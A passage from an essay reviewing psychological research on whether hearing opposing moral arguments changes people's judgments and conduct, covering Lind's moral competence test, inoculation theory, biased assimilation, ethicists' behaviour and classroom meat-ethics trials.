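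He did expect the substitute to be second best. In *Contemplating the Opposition*, Iordanou and Kuhn tested a similar idea, that opposing views have more effect when they come with a personal touch. Their experimental group gained more than the control group in understanding how argument works, and kept this advantage in a second year with a new topic. But the gain was in skill at argument, and the researchers left open how far it would extend to adults discussing questions they care deeply about.

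The opponent's manner may matter as well. Berkowitz and Gibbs found that pairs of students advanced more if they challenged and transformed each other's reasoning. In a later study by Walker, Hennig and Krettenauer (2000), which Li and Tomasello describe, that kind of talk was not strongly related to moral development. Children developed more if their partners drew out their opinions, repeated them back and were encouraging. This evidence is correlational too, but together the two studies make it hard to insist that a learner needs an adversary, and a friend who asks "why do you think that?" may do as well.

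### Can people judge an opponent's argument?

Hearing the other side can improve a person's judgment only if she can recognise a good argument when it goes against her. Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz in Germany, reports in *Moral competence and the democratic way of living* (2011) that most people are poor at this. Asked to rate arguments about a controversial decision, they approve of the ones that support their own opinion and reject the others. In the 1970s Lind created a test to measure how far a person can judge arguments by their quality instead. He first called it the Moral Judgment Test and later the Moral Competence Test.

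The person reads a story in which somebody makes a difficult decision, and says whether the decision was right. She then rates arguments for and against it on a nine-point scale, from complete rejection to complete agreement. The standard version has two stories, each with six arguments on either side, one for each of Kohlberg's stages. Nobody marks her opinion of the decision or any single rating as right or wrong. The score depends on the pattern of her ratings, and is the percentage of their variance that the quality level of the arguments explains:

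Score = 100 × (variation between quality levels ÷ total variation)

For example, a shortened version of the test uses the story of the found wallet. It has one argument on each side at each of three quality levels, and pupils rate each argument from −4 to +4. Two pupils, Anna and Ben, both think the finder should return the money.

| Argument | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| For returning it, low quality | +2 | −2 |
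| For returning it, medium quality | +3 | +1 |
| For returning it, high quality | +4 | +4 |
| For keeping it, low quality | −4 | −4 |
| For keeping it, medium quality | −3 | −1 |
| For keeping it, high quality | −2 | +2 |

Total variation is the sum of the squared distances between each rating and the pupil's average. Both pupils average zero, so we just square the ratings and add them up, which gives 58 for Anna and 42 for Ben. To find the variation between quality levels, we replace each rating with the pupil's average for that level and add up the squares again. Anna's averages for low, medium and high quality are −1, 0 and +1. Each counts twice because there are two arguments at each level, so her sum is 4. Ben's averages are −3, 0 and +3, so his sum is 36. Anna scores 100 × 4/58, about 7, and Ben scores 100 × 36/42, about 86.

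Anna notices how good an argument is, but she cares far more about whether it supports her view. She prefers even a poor argument for returning the money to the best argument for keeping it. Ben agrees with her about the wallet but can still see that the other side has a decent argument.

The score squares the differences, so a pupil who consistently preferred the worst arguments would score as high as one who consistently preferred the best. To tell them apart, we would have to look at the averages for each level. The test also relies on Kohlberg's ranking of reasons, so anyone who doubts that ranking should doubt that a high score shows good moral judgment. Within those limits, the test is useful to the debate about opposing arguments because it separates having the right opinion from being able to weigh the case against it.

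Lind also developed a way of teaching this ability, which he describes in *Moral Dilemma Discussion Revisited*. The teacher withholds her own opinion and gives up chairing the discussion. Phases of support and challenge alternate about every ten minutes, and the pupils rank their opponents' arguments. Lind reports that pupils gained more than 13 points a year on his test, compared with 6 points under Blatt's method.

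Pupils who rank their opponents' arguments in class are practising roughly what the test asks them to do. The lessons may therefore teach the right skill, or they may prepare pupils for the test. Lind also reports an effect size of 0.70 or higher, expressed as a correlation. If he means an ordinary comparison between two equal groups, that is a gain of nearly two standard deviations, more than four times the average for dilemma discussion in Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma's meta-analysis. Lind designed both the lessons and the test, so an effect this large needs independent confirmation.

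### Weakened counterarguments

Mill predicted that people will defend a belief badly if nobody challenges it. The American psychologist William McGuire tested a version of this in the early 1960s. He thought that someone who had never heard a case against her beliefs was like a person raised in a germ-free environment, who may be healthy but has no resistance. A counterargument too weak to change her mind might act like a vaccine and prompt her to build up defences.

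He needed beliefs that hardly anyone had questioned, and he chose mostly beliefs about health, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal and have a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis. In an experiment with Demetrios Papageorgis (1961), students prepared for an attack on such beliefs. Some worked on arguments for the belief, while others worked on arguments against it, together with refutations. In a later session they read an essay attacking the belief, then rated how far they agreed with the belief on a 15-point scale.

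Students who read no attack rated the beliefs at 12.6 on average. Those who read an attack without preparation rated them at 6.6. Students who had first worked on supporting arguments did little better, at 7.4, but those who had worked on counterarguments and refutations averaged 10.3. In a companion experiment, the protection extended to arguments the students had not met before, so they had not merely memorised replies.

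Later research has found smaller effects. John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) combined 54 comparisons in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*. People given this kind of treatment resisted persuasion about 0.43 standard deviations better than people given none. Their advantage over people given only supporting arguments was about half as large.

This is good evidence that one-sided teaching leaves beliefs fragile. It probably applies to some moral beliefs, since "stealing is wrong" is as close to a truism as the advice about teeth. A pupil who has only heard that stealing is wrong may have no answer when a friend says the shop is insured and nobody will lose anything. It would be better for her to hear that argument at school first.

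But McGuire's students were told which side was right and saw the opposing arguments together with their refutations, which Mill considered inadequate. This resembles Hand's directive teaching with the objections included, rather than the exposure to arguments for alternatives that the claim describes. Inoculation also works whether or not the belief is true. Health authorities later stopped recommending a yearly chest X-ray for everybody, and a well-inoculated student would have been slower to accept the change. The claim about moral learning depends on people being persuadable by good arguments, and inoculation makes them harder to persuade.

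### Reading the other side with a bias

McGuire's students had no side to defend until someone challenged them, whereas people come to a divisive subject ready to defend one. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 American undergraduates, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies that the researchers had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers switched the results around, so that the before-and-after comparison supported deterrence for some students and counted against it for others.

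Students on each side thought the study supporting their view was more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it had used. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it, and opponents more opposed. If this is how people normally respond, giving a divided class the arguments on both sides will divide it further.

Researchers have since repeatedly found that people rate evidence more highly when it suits them, but the polarisation has been harder to reproduce. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) found it when they asked people to describe how their attitudes had changed, as Lord and his co-authors had done, but not when they compared people's attitudes before and after. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, reports three large survey experiments on gun control,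 the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides generally moved a little in the direction of the information they were given, even when it went against their views.

So people seem to read the other side's case unfairly, but reading it seldom drives them further away. Biased rating can be reasonable, because a person with good grounds for an opinion has some reason to suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts it. But the students in 1979 went beyond that when they praised or criticised the same method depending on its result.

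This bias may also have a remedy. Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. The bias disappeared in other students, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Presenting both sides and appealing for fairness, as a teacher might do, is therefore not enough. Pupils need to be taught to ask a specific question about their own reading.

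Mill admitted in *On Liberty* that free discussion often makes committed partisans worse, and that the people who benefit are calmer and more disinterested bystanders. This defence of discussion is reasonable if the purpose is to improve public opinion over the years, but it is weaker for a classroom, where the pupil with the strongest feelings about a subject may be the one whose conduct most needs to change.

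### How often do reasons change a moral decision?

The death penalty experiments dealt with evidence about a fact, whereas *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (Matthew Stanley and colleagues, 2018) looked at moral reasons. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then evaluated reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both. Afterwards they could change their decision.

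Most people did not change their minds, whichever reasons they had seen. Those who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small. People's first decisions predicted their final ones much better than the reasons they saw did. As in Lind's research, people rated the reasons on their own side more highly.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single encounter with the opposing case will often reverse a decision. They are weaker evidence against other versions of the claim. Dilemmas have respectable reasons on both sides, so a participant could take the opposing reasons seriously and still sensibly keep to her choice. A yes-or-no decision also does not record smaller changes, such as becoming less certain. And Mill's claim about understanding requires only that people know better why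 they chose as they did.

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) found in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* that moral judgments shifted more under particular conditions. Participants read about a harmless case of consensual incest between an adult brother and sister, which most people condemn at once. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the act was acceptable. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because of the risk of birth defects, a risk absent here because the couple had used contraception. The weak argument was that the act brought more love into the world. Some participants had to judge immediately, while others had to wait two minutes first.

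The strong argument made people more tolerant of the act than the weak one did, but only if they had the two minutes. This suggests that people can tell a good argument from a bad one even when they dislike its conclusion, if they have time to think. A lively debate, in which the next speaker starts as soon as the last one stops, may therefore be a poor setting for changing anyone's mind. But the finding comes from one experiment on a very unusual case. Many people condemn such an act without being able to say why, and an argument may influence them more there than on a question where they have reasons of their own.

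Studies that cover more issues give a better idea of what ordinary moral arguments do. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked Americans to rate their agreement, from −100 to 100, with a position on each of nine issues, including pornography, suicide, police violence, universal healthcare and same-sex marriage. About a week later they rated the same positions again, and 375 of them passed the attention checks. A randomly chosen third received no arguments. Before the second rating, the others read a few sentences in favour of each position, which gave one of two kinds of argument.

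"Individualizing" arguments appealed to care and fairness (for example, everyone should have access to the doctors they need). "Binding" arguments appealed to loyalty, authority or purity (for example, universal healthcare would keep the country strong against its enemies). The researchers expected individualizing arguments to work on everybody and binding arguments to work only on conservatives, because surveys show that conservatives value all of these things while liberals mainly value care and fairness.

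Compared with reading no arguments, reading individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives about nine points towards the positions, or roughly half a standard deviation. Binding arguments moved conservatives eight points, or 0.44 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on liberals, whose average shifted two points the other way. Within each group that read arguments, people who placed more value on what the arguments appealed to moved more, even after accounting for their politics.

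The shift of half a standard deviation is only nine points on a 200-point scale, which will seldom take anyone from disagreement to agreement. The findings of Jansson and Strimling and those of Stanley's group could therefore both be right, because reasons could move many people slightly but reverse few decisions. The shifts might add up if people met such arguments for years, but the researchers took their second measurement immediately after the arguments, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted even a day.

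The experiment also fits Aristotle's view that an argument needs something in the listener to appeal to. If a class hears only one kind of reason for returning a wallet, some pupils who would have responded to another kind may be unmoved. A discussion among pupils with different values is likely to produce more kinds of reason than one teacher would think of. But this advantage comes from variety, which a teacher could also provide by giving several kinds of reason for the same conclusion.

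Matching an argument to a person's values also doesn't make it a good argument. Jansson and Strimling suggest that an argument may persuade because it "feels right" to the listener, without much careful thought. Each of their respondents read arguments for only one side. If they had also read an equally well-matched argument for the opposite position, some or all of the nine points might have disappeared, unless one argument was better and the respondents could tell.

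## Do moral arguments change what people do?

Jansson and Strimling's respondents moved nine points on a rating scale, but nobody checked whether they then acted differently. Most research on classroom dilemma discussion has the same limitation. Conduct is much harder to measure than opinion because it mostly happens out of researchers' sight, and people who know somebody is watching may behave better than usual.

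### Judging and acting

Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) reviewed more than seventy studies that compared people's moral reasoning, usually measured on Kohlberg's scale or a similar one, with their behaviour. Most found some connection, but its strength depended on the kind of behaviour. It was clearest for juvenile delinquents, who reasoned at lower stages than other young people. People at higher stages also tended to be more honest and generous, but these findings were less consistent.

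Of Blasi's results, those on social pressure most weaken the case for relying on argument. People who reasoned at higher moral stages were better at keeping their own opinion when others disagreed, but Blasi found little evidence that those at the highest stage were better at acting against the group. Such a pupil might still think the wallet should be returned, but take her share of the cash when her friends divided it.

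This evidence is correlational, so it can't show that better moral reasoning improves conduct. Delinquents have often missed a lot of school, and scores on Kohlberg's interview depend partly on how well people explain themselves. Fluent pupils may score higher and also stay out of trouble for reasons other than their moral reasoning.

Blasi thought that a judgment leads to action when a person regards being moral as part of who she is, because ignoring the judgment would mean betraying herself. This is close to Curren's idea that children who see themselves as moral will not want to make exceptions of themselves. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer (2016) tested Blasi's idea in *Does Moral Identity Effectively Predict Moral Behavior?*, which combined 111 studies. The average correlation between moral identity and moral behaviour was 0.22, so identity was associated with about five percent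 of the variation in what people did. If Blasi was right, either moral identity is only part of what connects judgment to action, or psychologists measure it badly.

### Reasons that come afterwards

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave a different explanation of why arguments might have little effect. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that someone who hears about an act usually feels at once that it is right or wrong, and that this feeling, or "intuition", produces the judgment. He thought reasoning mostly comes afterwards, when she has to justify her judgment to other people. She then defends it as a lawyer defends a client, rather than looking for the truth. On this view, teaching pupils to argue about ethics may mainly make them better at defending the judgments they already hold.

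However, Haidt's model gives argument a larger role than his title suggests. He thought people seldom change their own minds by reasoning alone, but that one person's reasons can change another's judgment by giving her a new intuition. Telling a pupil "He'll be worrying about it" may work because it makes the pupil picture the owner searching his pockets. Haidt also thought that people adopt their friends' judgments without hearing any reasons. His model therefore suggests that discussion works better than private reflection, although Binfet's small experiment with Canadian pupils found no difference between the two.

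Some support for the model came from interviews that Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) described in *Moral Dumbfounding*. They told 30 students several stories, including the one about the brother and sister that Paxton's group later used, and another about a woman who eats a piece of a corpse that her laboratory was going to burn. The interviewer then challenged every reason a student gave for condemning the act. On these stories, students often gave up one reason after another, admitted they could not explain their judgment, and kept it anyway. They were much better at giving and defending reasons for their judgments about the Heinz dilemma.

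Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) disputed this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They asked whether people believed the siblings would come to no harm, and many did not. A student who says the affair might ruin the siblings' relationship, and is told that in the story it didn't, may stop arguing without being convinced. After excluding everyone who had such doubts or appealed to a moral rule, the researchers found hardly anybody who condemned the act without a reason.

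In reply, Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) reported in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that people who cited possible harm often didn't apply that reason to other cases, such as contact sports, so it may have been an excuse after all. The dispute is still open, but it concerns a narrow range of judgments. At most, the interviews show that people can keep condemning a few bizarre acts after losing the argument. Deciding whether to keep a found wallet is more like the Heinz dilemma, because most people can say why keeping it would be wrong.

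### Do ethicists behave better?

Professors of ethics spend their careers on moral arguments, so if such arguments improve conduct, these professors should behave at least slightly better than their colleagues. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors in a series of studies and found that they did no better on a wide range of measures. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) lists the behaviours studied, including giving to charity, donating blood, voting, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with one's mother, littering and stealing library books.

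The gap between the ethicists' opinions and conduct was clearest on eating meat. In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey, 60 percent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists and 45 percent of the other professors had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

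*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner, 2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on the great majority of issues. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists had stricter opinions and reported eating less meat.

These professors have probably had more exposure to arguments for alternatives than anyone else. They read the best case for each side of a question, teach it to students and reply to it in print. If such exposure reliably formed good conduct, their behaviour should have shown some sign of it. Perhaps experts can always find an argument that permits what they already intended to do.

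The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because nobody knows how the ethicists would have behaved if they had gone into another field. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested that studying ethics may have had whatever effect it was going to have on them when they were undergraduates, and that by middle age their habits are settled. Schwitzgebel himself suggests that people aim to be about as good as those around them. On this view, an ethicist who becomes convinced that she should give away a tenth of her salary still gives only as much as her colleagues, who give less than that. This would fit the German mentoring trial, in which changing the company children kept affected how they behaved.

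### Fifty minutes on meat

An experiment with students avoids most of these problems. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) split 1,332 students from four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. For one week, one group studied the ethics of eating meat, and the other, the control group, studied the ethics of giving to charity.

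Two of the three researchers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is famous for his arguments against eating animals, expected the meat class to change what students bought. The third, Schwitzgebel, was thinking of the ethics professors and expected no detectable difference.

Students in the meat group had to read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that modern farming makes animals suffer a great deal and that our enjoyment of the taste of meat does not justify causing so much suffering. The students then discussed the article for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant and up to 24 other students. They could also watch an eleven-minute film with footage from factory farms, and a third said they had seen all of it. The charity group read an article by Singer on world poverty, held a discussion of the same length, and could watch a film about hunger.

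About a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. To find out what they ate, the researchers obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made with their student cards at campus restaurants and shops. The students did not know that anyone would examine these records, so they had no reason to buy different food to please the researchers.

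Among purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. So the class seems to have prevented about one in eight meat purchases. With small purchases such as drinks and snacks included, the meat group's share fell from 28 to 25 percent, a similar relative reduction.

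Hardly anybody gave up meat altogether. Among students who bought little meat after the class, the researchers found only two whose purchases were clearly vegetarian, and one of those had been vegetarian from the start. Many students had apparently cut down a little. The effect lasted at least several weeks and showed no sign of fading, but the records became sparse towards the end of term.

There are reasons for caution. Assignment to classes was close to random in the spring, but less so in the autumn. The researchers had not planned to use the card records, so they could not register their analysis in advance. Their original plan relied on $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. With these, 10 percent of each group bought a vegetarian or vegan meal, so the class made no visible difference. But only a third of students used their vouchers, too few to rule out an effect of several percentage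 points.

It is also unclear how far the class exposed students to arguments for alternatives. The assigned reading was one-sided, with nothing in defence of eating meat. In the discussion that followed, the teaching assistants presented both sides and encouraged debate, but all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Final agreement with Rachels's conclusion varied widely by assistant; it was 59 percent among one assistant's students and 27 percent among another's. The experiment could not separate the effects of the reading from those of the discussion.

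The researchers chose meat as the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good arguments should move students in one direction. On a more evenly balanced question, a class might persuade some students to do more of something and others to do less, and neither change would show in the average. A fairer test of exposure to alternatives would check whether students acted on whatever conclusion they reached.

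Discouragingly, the study found only a weak link between students' moral judgments and what they bought. The correlation between thinking that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical and the share of meat in a student's later purchases was only −0.13. Even students' stated plans to choose other food correlated at only −0.22 with what they bought. Many students who agreed with Rachels kept buying burgers, and some who disagreed with him must have bought fewer. If the argument worked by changing people's judgment, the purchases of students who judged eating factory-farmed meat unethical should have differed more from other students' purchases.

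Schwitzgebel and his co-authors suggest several other ways students might have come to eat less meat. A student who already thought meat was wrong may have finally planned to choose something else at lunch. Another may have found ham less appetising after reading about pigs, without deciding whether eating it was wrong. A third may have noticed that her teaching assistant was vegetarian and seemed normal. Each would count as a change in conduct, but the second and third owe little to the quality of the argument.

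The charity class is a further reason not to generalise. It had much the same design as the meat class, which moved opinion towards the assigned conclusion, but it moved opinion, if anything, the other way. Nobody tracked students' donations, but the questionnaire included a question about spending large sums on luxuries, which Singer condemns in his article. On a scale from −3 to +3, students who had just studied the article were *less* inclined to say that they would avoid such spending (an average of −0.33) than students who had spent the week on meat (0.04). The charity students may have resented the criticism, or they may have realised how much Singer was asking of them, since he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury.

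### What the film added

The gruesome footage might have produced the whole effect on meat purchases. The second study covered 730 students at the same university in the autumn of 2019. All of them read and discussed Rachels, but only about half the discussion groups began with the film. In the other groups, the teaching assistants tried to keep the conversation relatively unemotional. This time, most of the assistants ate meat. The researchers compared the students' purchases with those of 226 students who had not taken any of the courses.

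The film of suffering animals made no detectable difference to students' opinions. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35 to 51 percent in the groups that saw it, and from 37 to 56 percent in the groups that didn't. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 36 percent of those who had seen the film pledged, compared with 41 percent of those who hadn't. A calm discussion of an article was at least as persuasive as a shorter discussion with the film.

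The purchases tell a less tidy story:

| Group | Meat share, all purchases (before → after) | Meat share, purchases of $4.99 or more (before → after) |
|---|---|---|
| No class | 30.7% → 30.4% | 52.0% → 53.0% |
| Reading and discussion | 29.8% → 25.1% | 50.0% → 46.8% |
| Reading, discussion and film | 29.6% → 20.9% | 51.4% → 36.7% |

The fall among students who saw the film is unlikely to be due to chance. Without the film, the fall in all purchases only just reached statistical significance, and the fall in larger purchases did not. The researchers had card records for only 113 of the students who took the class, so they had about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their first study. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that the film was probably not necessary. This is reasonable, because they had preregistered the direction of the effect and the first study had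 found the same thing. But the film may still have added a good deal, since the fall in larger purchases was more than four times as big with it.

The study cannot show whether argument or emotion caused the effect. Rachels's article describes what happens to animals on factory farms, and a reader may feel sick at the description while also following the reasoning. No group saw the film without the argument, so the study can show only what the film added to the argument. Measuring what the argument adds to the film would require a film-only group.

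Students whose assistants ate meat reduced their meat purchases (from 28 to 23 percent) about as much as students whose assistants were vegetarian (from 30 to 23 percent). This makes it less likely that the first result depended on having a vegetarian assistant. However, students were somewhat more likely to pledge if their assistant said she was vegetarian than if she said she was not. In one group, a student stood up and announced that he or she would take the pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Pledge rates ranged from 5 to 79 percent between groups, which is hard to explain by the merits of the article, since all the groups had read it.

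Students again did not always act on their moral judgments. Among those who agreed after the class that eating meat is unethical, 35 percent of larger purchases still contained meat, compared with 50 percent among those who did not agree. That difference is bigger than the first study's correlation might suggest, but many students who judged eating meat unethical still bought it.

### A talk that worked and a documentary that didn't

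Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante ran a similar trial with a different message. They randomly assigned ten economics classes at Occidental College, also in California, to hear a talk about either meat or economic inequality. The meat talk included about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on health. It ended with encouragement to eat less meat, and students also received a list of plant-based meals in the dining halls.

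Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, then followed 213 of these students through more than 100,000 meals. Over the three years, those who had heard the talk were 5.6 percentage points less likely to choose meat than they would have been if they had changed only as much as the control group. The estimates for each year were as follows:

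| Year after the talk | All participants | Students present all three years |
|---|---|---|
| First | −4.6 points | −7.5 points |
| Second | −6.4 points | −7.9 points |
| Third | −9.7 points | −9.7 points |

The effect was roughly constant among students who were in the sample throughout. It seems to grow in the first column mostly because older students, who responded less, left the sample when they graduated.

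Other accounts of the same trial differ about the first year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say that meat purchases in the treated group had gradually returned to about their old level by the end of that year. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* says that the effect was strongest in the first semester but remained significant all year. The accounts may rely on different calculations, since the three-year estimates, unlike a simple percentage, adjust for the date of each meal and each student's earlier habits. Either way, Jalil's group randomised only ten classes, so one unusual class could strongly influence the result.

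If the effect is real, it is the longest-lasting change in conduct in any of these studies. But the trial is the weakest support for the claim about moral learning, because the talk was advocacy. The speaker addressed the case for eating meat only by correcting what he regarded as misconceptions about protein. Nearly half the talk also concerned the students' own health, which is not a moral reason to eat lentils. A student who switched to lentils for her heart would be acting from self-interest, like Kant's merchant, who charged fair prices because it was good for trade.

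Moral advocacy on its own did worse in a related trial. *Changing Hearts and Plates* compared college students given a pamphlet asking them to stop eating meat for the sake of farmed animals with students given one that did not mention diet. Data from over 200,000 food purchases showed no lasting effect across the whole group. Some students cut down on some kinds of meat during the first semester, but the change disappeared within about two months. The contrast with Riverside may come from the discussion there, since a pamphlet takes only a few minutes to read and nobody has to discuss it. It may also come from the number of subjects, since a trial this size is less likely to produce a large effect by chance.

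*Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) shows how badly the usual measurements can mislead. The researchers showed American adults either a twenty-minute documentary about the harm that meat does to health, animals and the environment, or a motivational speech. Twelve days later, in a survey that appeared unrelated, they asked participants what they had eaten in the past week. The documentary group reported eating under an ounce less meat and animal products than the other group, with a margin of error from six ounces less to five ounces more.

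In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weaker method from earlier studies, asking viewers straight after the film what they intended to eat. People who had seen the documentary were more than three times as likely to say they would cut down. In a third experiment, the researchers recruited people interested in nutrition and added a pledge, goal-setting exercises and a reminder email, but still found no change in what people said they had eaten.

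The documentary tested a broad kind of persuasion. It was chosen for features such as social norms, practical suggestions and disgust, and it gave no arguments for the other side. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that reasoning changes what people do, and almost none against the idea that debate does. It is a strong reason to distrust any study that stops at intentions, including the one at Riverside, where students themselves reported whether they had kept their pledges.

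The results of wider research on diet are closer to those of the documentary than to those of the Riverside classes. The Humane and Sustainable Food Lab, a research group at Stanford University, combined the most rigorous randomised trials of ways to reduce consumption of meat and other animal products. It found an average effect of about 0.07 standard deviations and concluded that no theory, message or method of delivery was well validated. According to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*, trials that aimed only at red and processed meat had a larger effect of 0.25 standard deviations, but people in those trials may have switched to chicken and fish.

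Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that the meta-analysis left out small studies unnecessarily, kept only one outcome from each study, and relied on a lot of guesswork when converting results to a common scale. These faults make the exact average doubtful, but correcting them would not turn mostly tiny effects into large ones. Most of the trials used messages or changes to menus, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of an hour of serious discussion. The Riverside result could be an exception because it came from such a discussion, or because the participants were young Californians who were already half inclined to eat less meat.

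### Giving

Donations are easier to interpret than lunch choices, because donors gain nothing tangible and their health isn't a factor. In *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (2020), Matthew Lindauer, Marcus Mayorga and colleagues gave some participants a version of Singer's best-known argument: since you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, you should also give up a similar amount of money to save a child far away. The text added that evolution has made us care more about people nearby, but that this doesn't make distant people matter less. Other participants saw a picture of a single child in need.

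The drowning child argument and the picture both increased donations, and neither was detectably better. Combining them did not clearly increase donations further. If only feelings move people, we would expect the picture to have raised donations much more than the argument did. But the argument also describes a vivid scene, and Haidt could say that it works by transferring an intuition about the child in the pond to the distant child.

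Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman later held a contest to find an argument that would make people give more to charity. Schwitzgebel announced the result in his blog post *Contest Winner!* (2020). To test the entries, they gave participants a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 and let them promise some of it to charity. Those who read the winning argument, by Lindauer and Singer, promised an average of $3.98, compared with $2.58 for those who read a passage about physics.

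The argument was that $25 can prevent a child in a poor country from going blind, that most parents would pay at least a thousand times as much to save their own child's sight, and that a stranger's child must matter at least a thousandth as much as one's own. Its premises are open to dispute, but it also appeals to parents' fears, and nobody presented the case for keeping the money. Participants made their decision minutes later, about a sum that most of them would never receive, so the result shows that an argument can influence an immediate decision, but not whether anyone gave more the following month.

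Thinking harder can make people less generous. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic told some participants about research showing that people give more to one named victim than to many anonymous ones. Among participants who then read about a hungry girl called Rokia, those who had heard about the research gave about half as much as those who had not. Among participants who read statistics about hunger, hearing about the research did not increase donations. The explanation made giving more consistent by reducing the larger donations.

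### Effort and cooperation

Climate campaigns, like the documentary, change people's opinions more than the effort they make. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Several strengthened people's beliefs about climate change or their support for climate policies by two or three percent, and one that aroused negative emotions made them noticeably more willing to share information. Participants could also do a tedious on-screen task to have the researchers pay for real trees. None of the interventions increased the number of trees, and some reduced it.

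The eleven interventions were mostly psychological techniques, such as writing a letter to someone in a future generation or making climate change feel less distant. Only a few contained what a philosopher would call a moral argument, and none presented the case for doing nothing. The trial therefore tested whether brief persuasion can produce effort, and found that it usually can't.

Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó (2014) came closest to isolating the effect of a moral reason, in *"Do the Right Thing"*. Their participants repeatedly played a game in which each could keep some money or put it into a common pot. The group earned the most if everyone contributed, but each player earned more by holding back. Partway through, some players read a message that argued for contributing by appealing to the golden rule, that we should treat others as we would like them to treat us. Others read a utilitarian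 argument that the moral action is the one that produces the most for everyone together. A third group read advice to contribute without a reason, and a fourth read no message.

Both moral messages increased contributions more than the plain advice did, so people were responding to something besides being told what to do. Players heard only a reason to contribute, but they could see the opposing reason for themselves, because holding back was profitable. When the message was the only restraint, they soon began to hold back again. In another version of the game, where players could pay to fine each other after every round, the increase lasted.

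## Do rules or corrected examples teach conduct better?

Most of what adults tell small children is like the plain advice that some of the Dal Bós' players read. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) note in *Rational learners and parochial norms* that parents rarely teach moral rules explicitly, and that when they do, they typically just say "no!" or "don't!". If such instructions work well enough, or if children can learn good conduct from having particular acts corrected, schools have less need for arguments.

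### What rules do well and badly

A rule is quick to teach. A six-year-old who is told "Take lost property to the office" can act on it the same afternoon. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks only a "sadistic parent" would leave a child to learn through reward and punishment what the parent could simply tell her (Joshua May, *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, 2023).

A rule is also easy to check, because the teacher only has to find out whether the wallet reached the office, not assess anybody's reasons. And a clear rule leaves less room for excuses. A pupil who weighs each case on its merits may persuade herself that this owner can spare the money, especially if Haidt is right that people reason like lawyers.

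Young children adopt rules readily, perhaps too readily. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that three-year-olds who saw an adult do something once could conclude that it ought to be done that way. Bownds (2016), in *3-year olds infer social norms*, reports that the children even objected when others broke the rule they had inferred, although the adult had done nothing to suggest one.

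Even the simplest moral rules have exceptions that children must learn in another way. Joshua May points out that parents tell children not to lie, cheat or steal, but rarely spell out when these rules don't apply. Children learn about white lies later, partly by noticing that nobody gets punished for them and that they don't much mind being told one themselves.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose a pupil promises to keep a friend's secret, and he then tells her that he kept the wallet. She has learned to keep promises and not to help thieves, but she can't tell from either rule which matters more.

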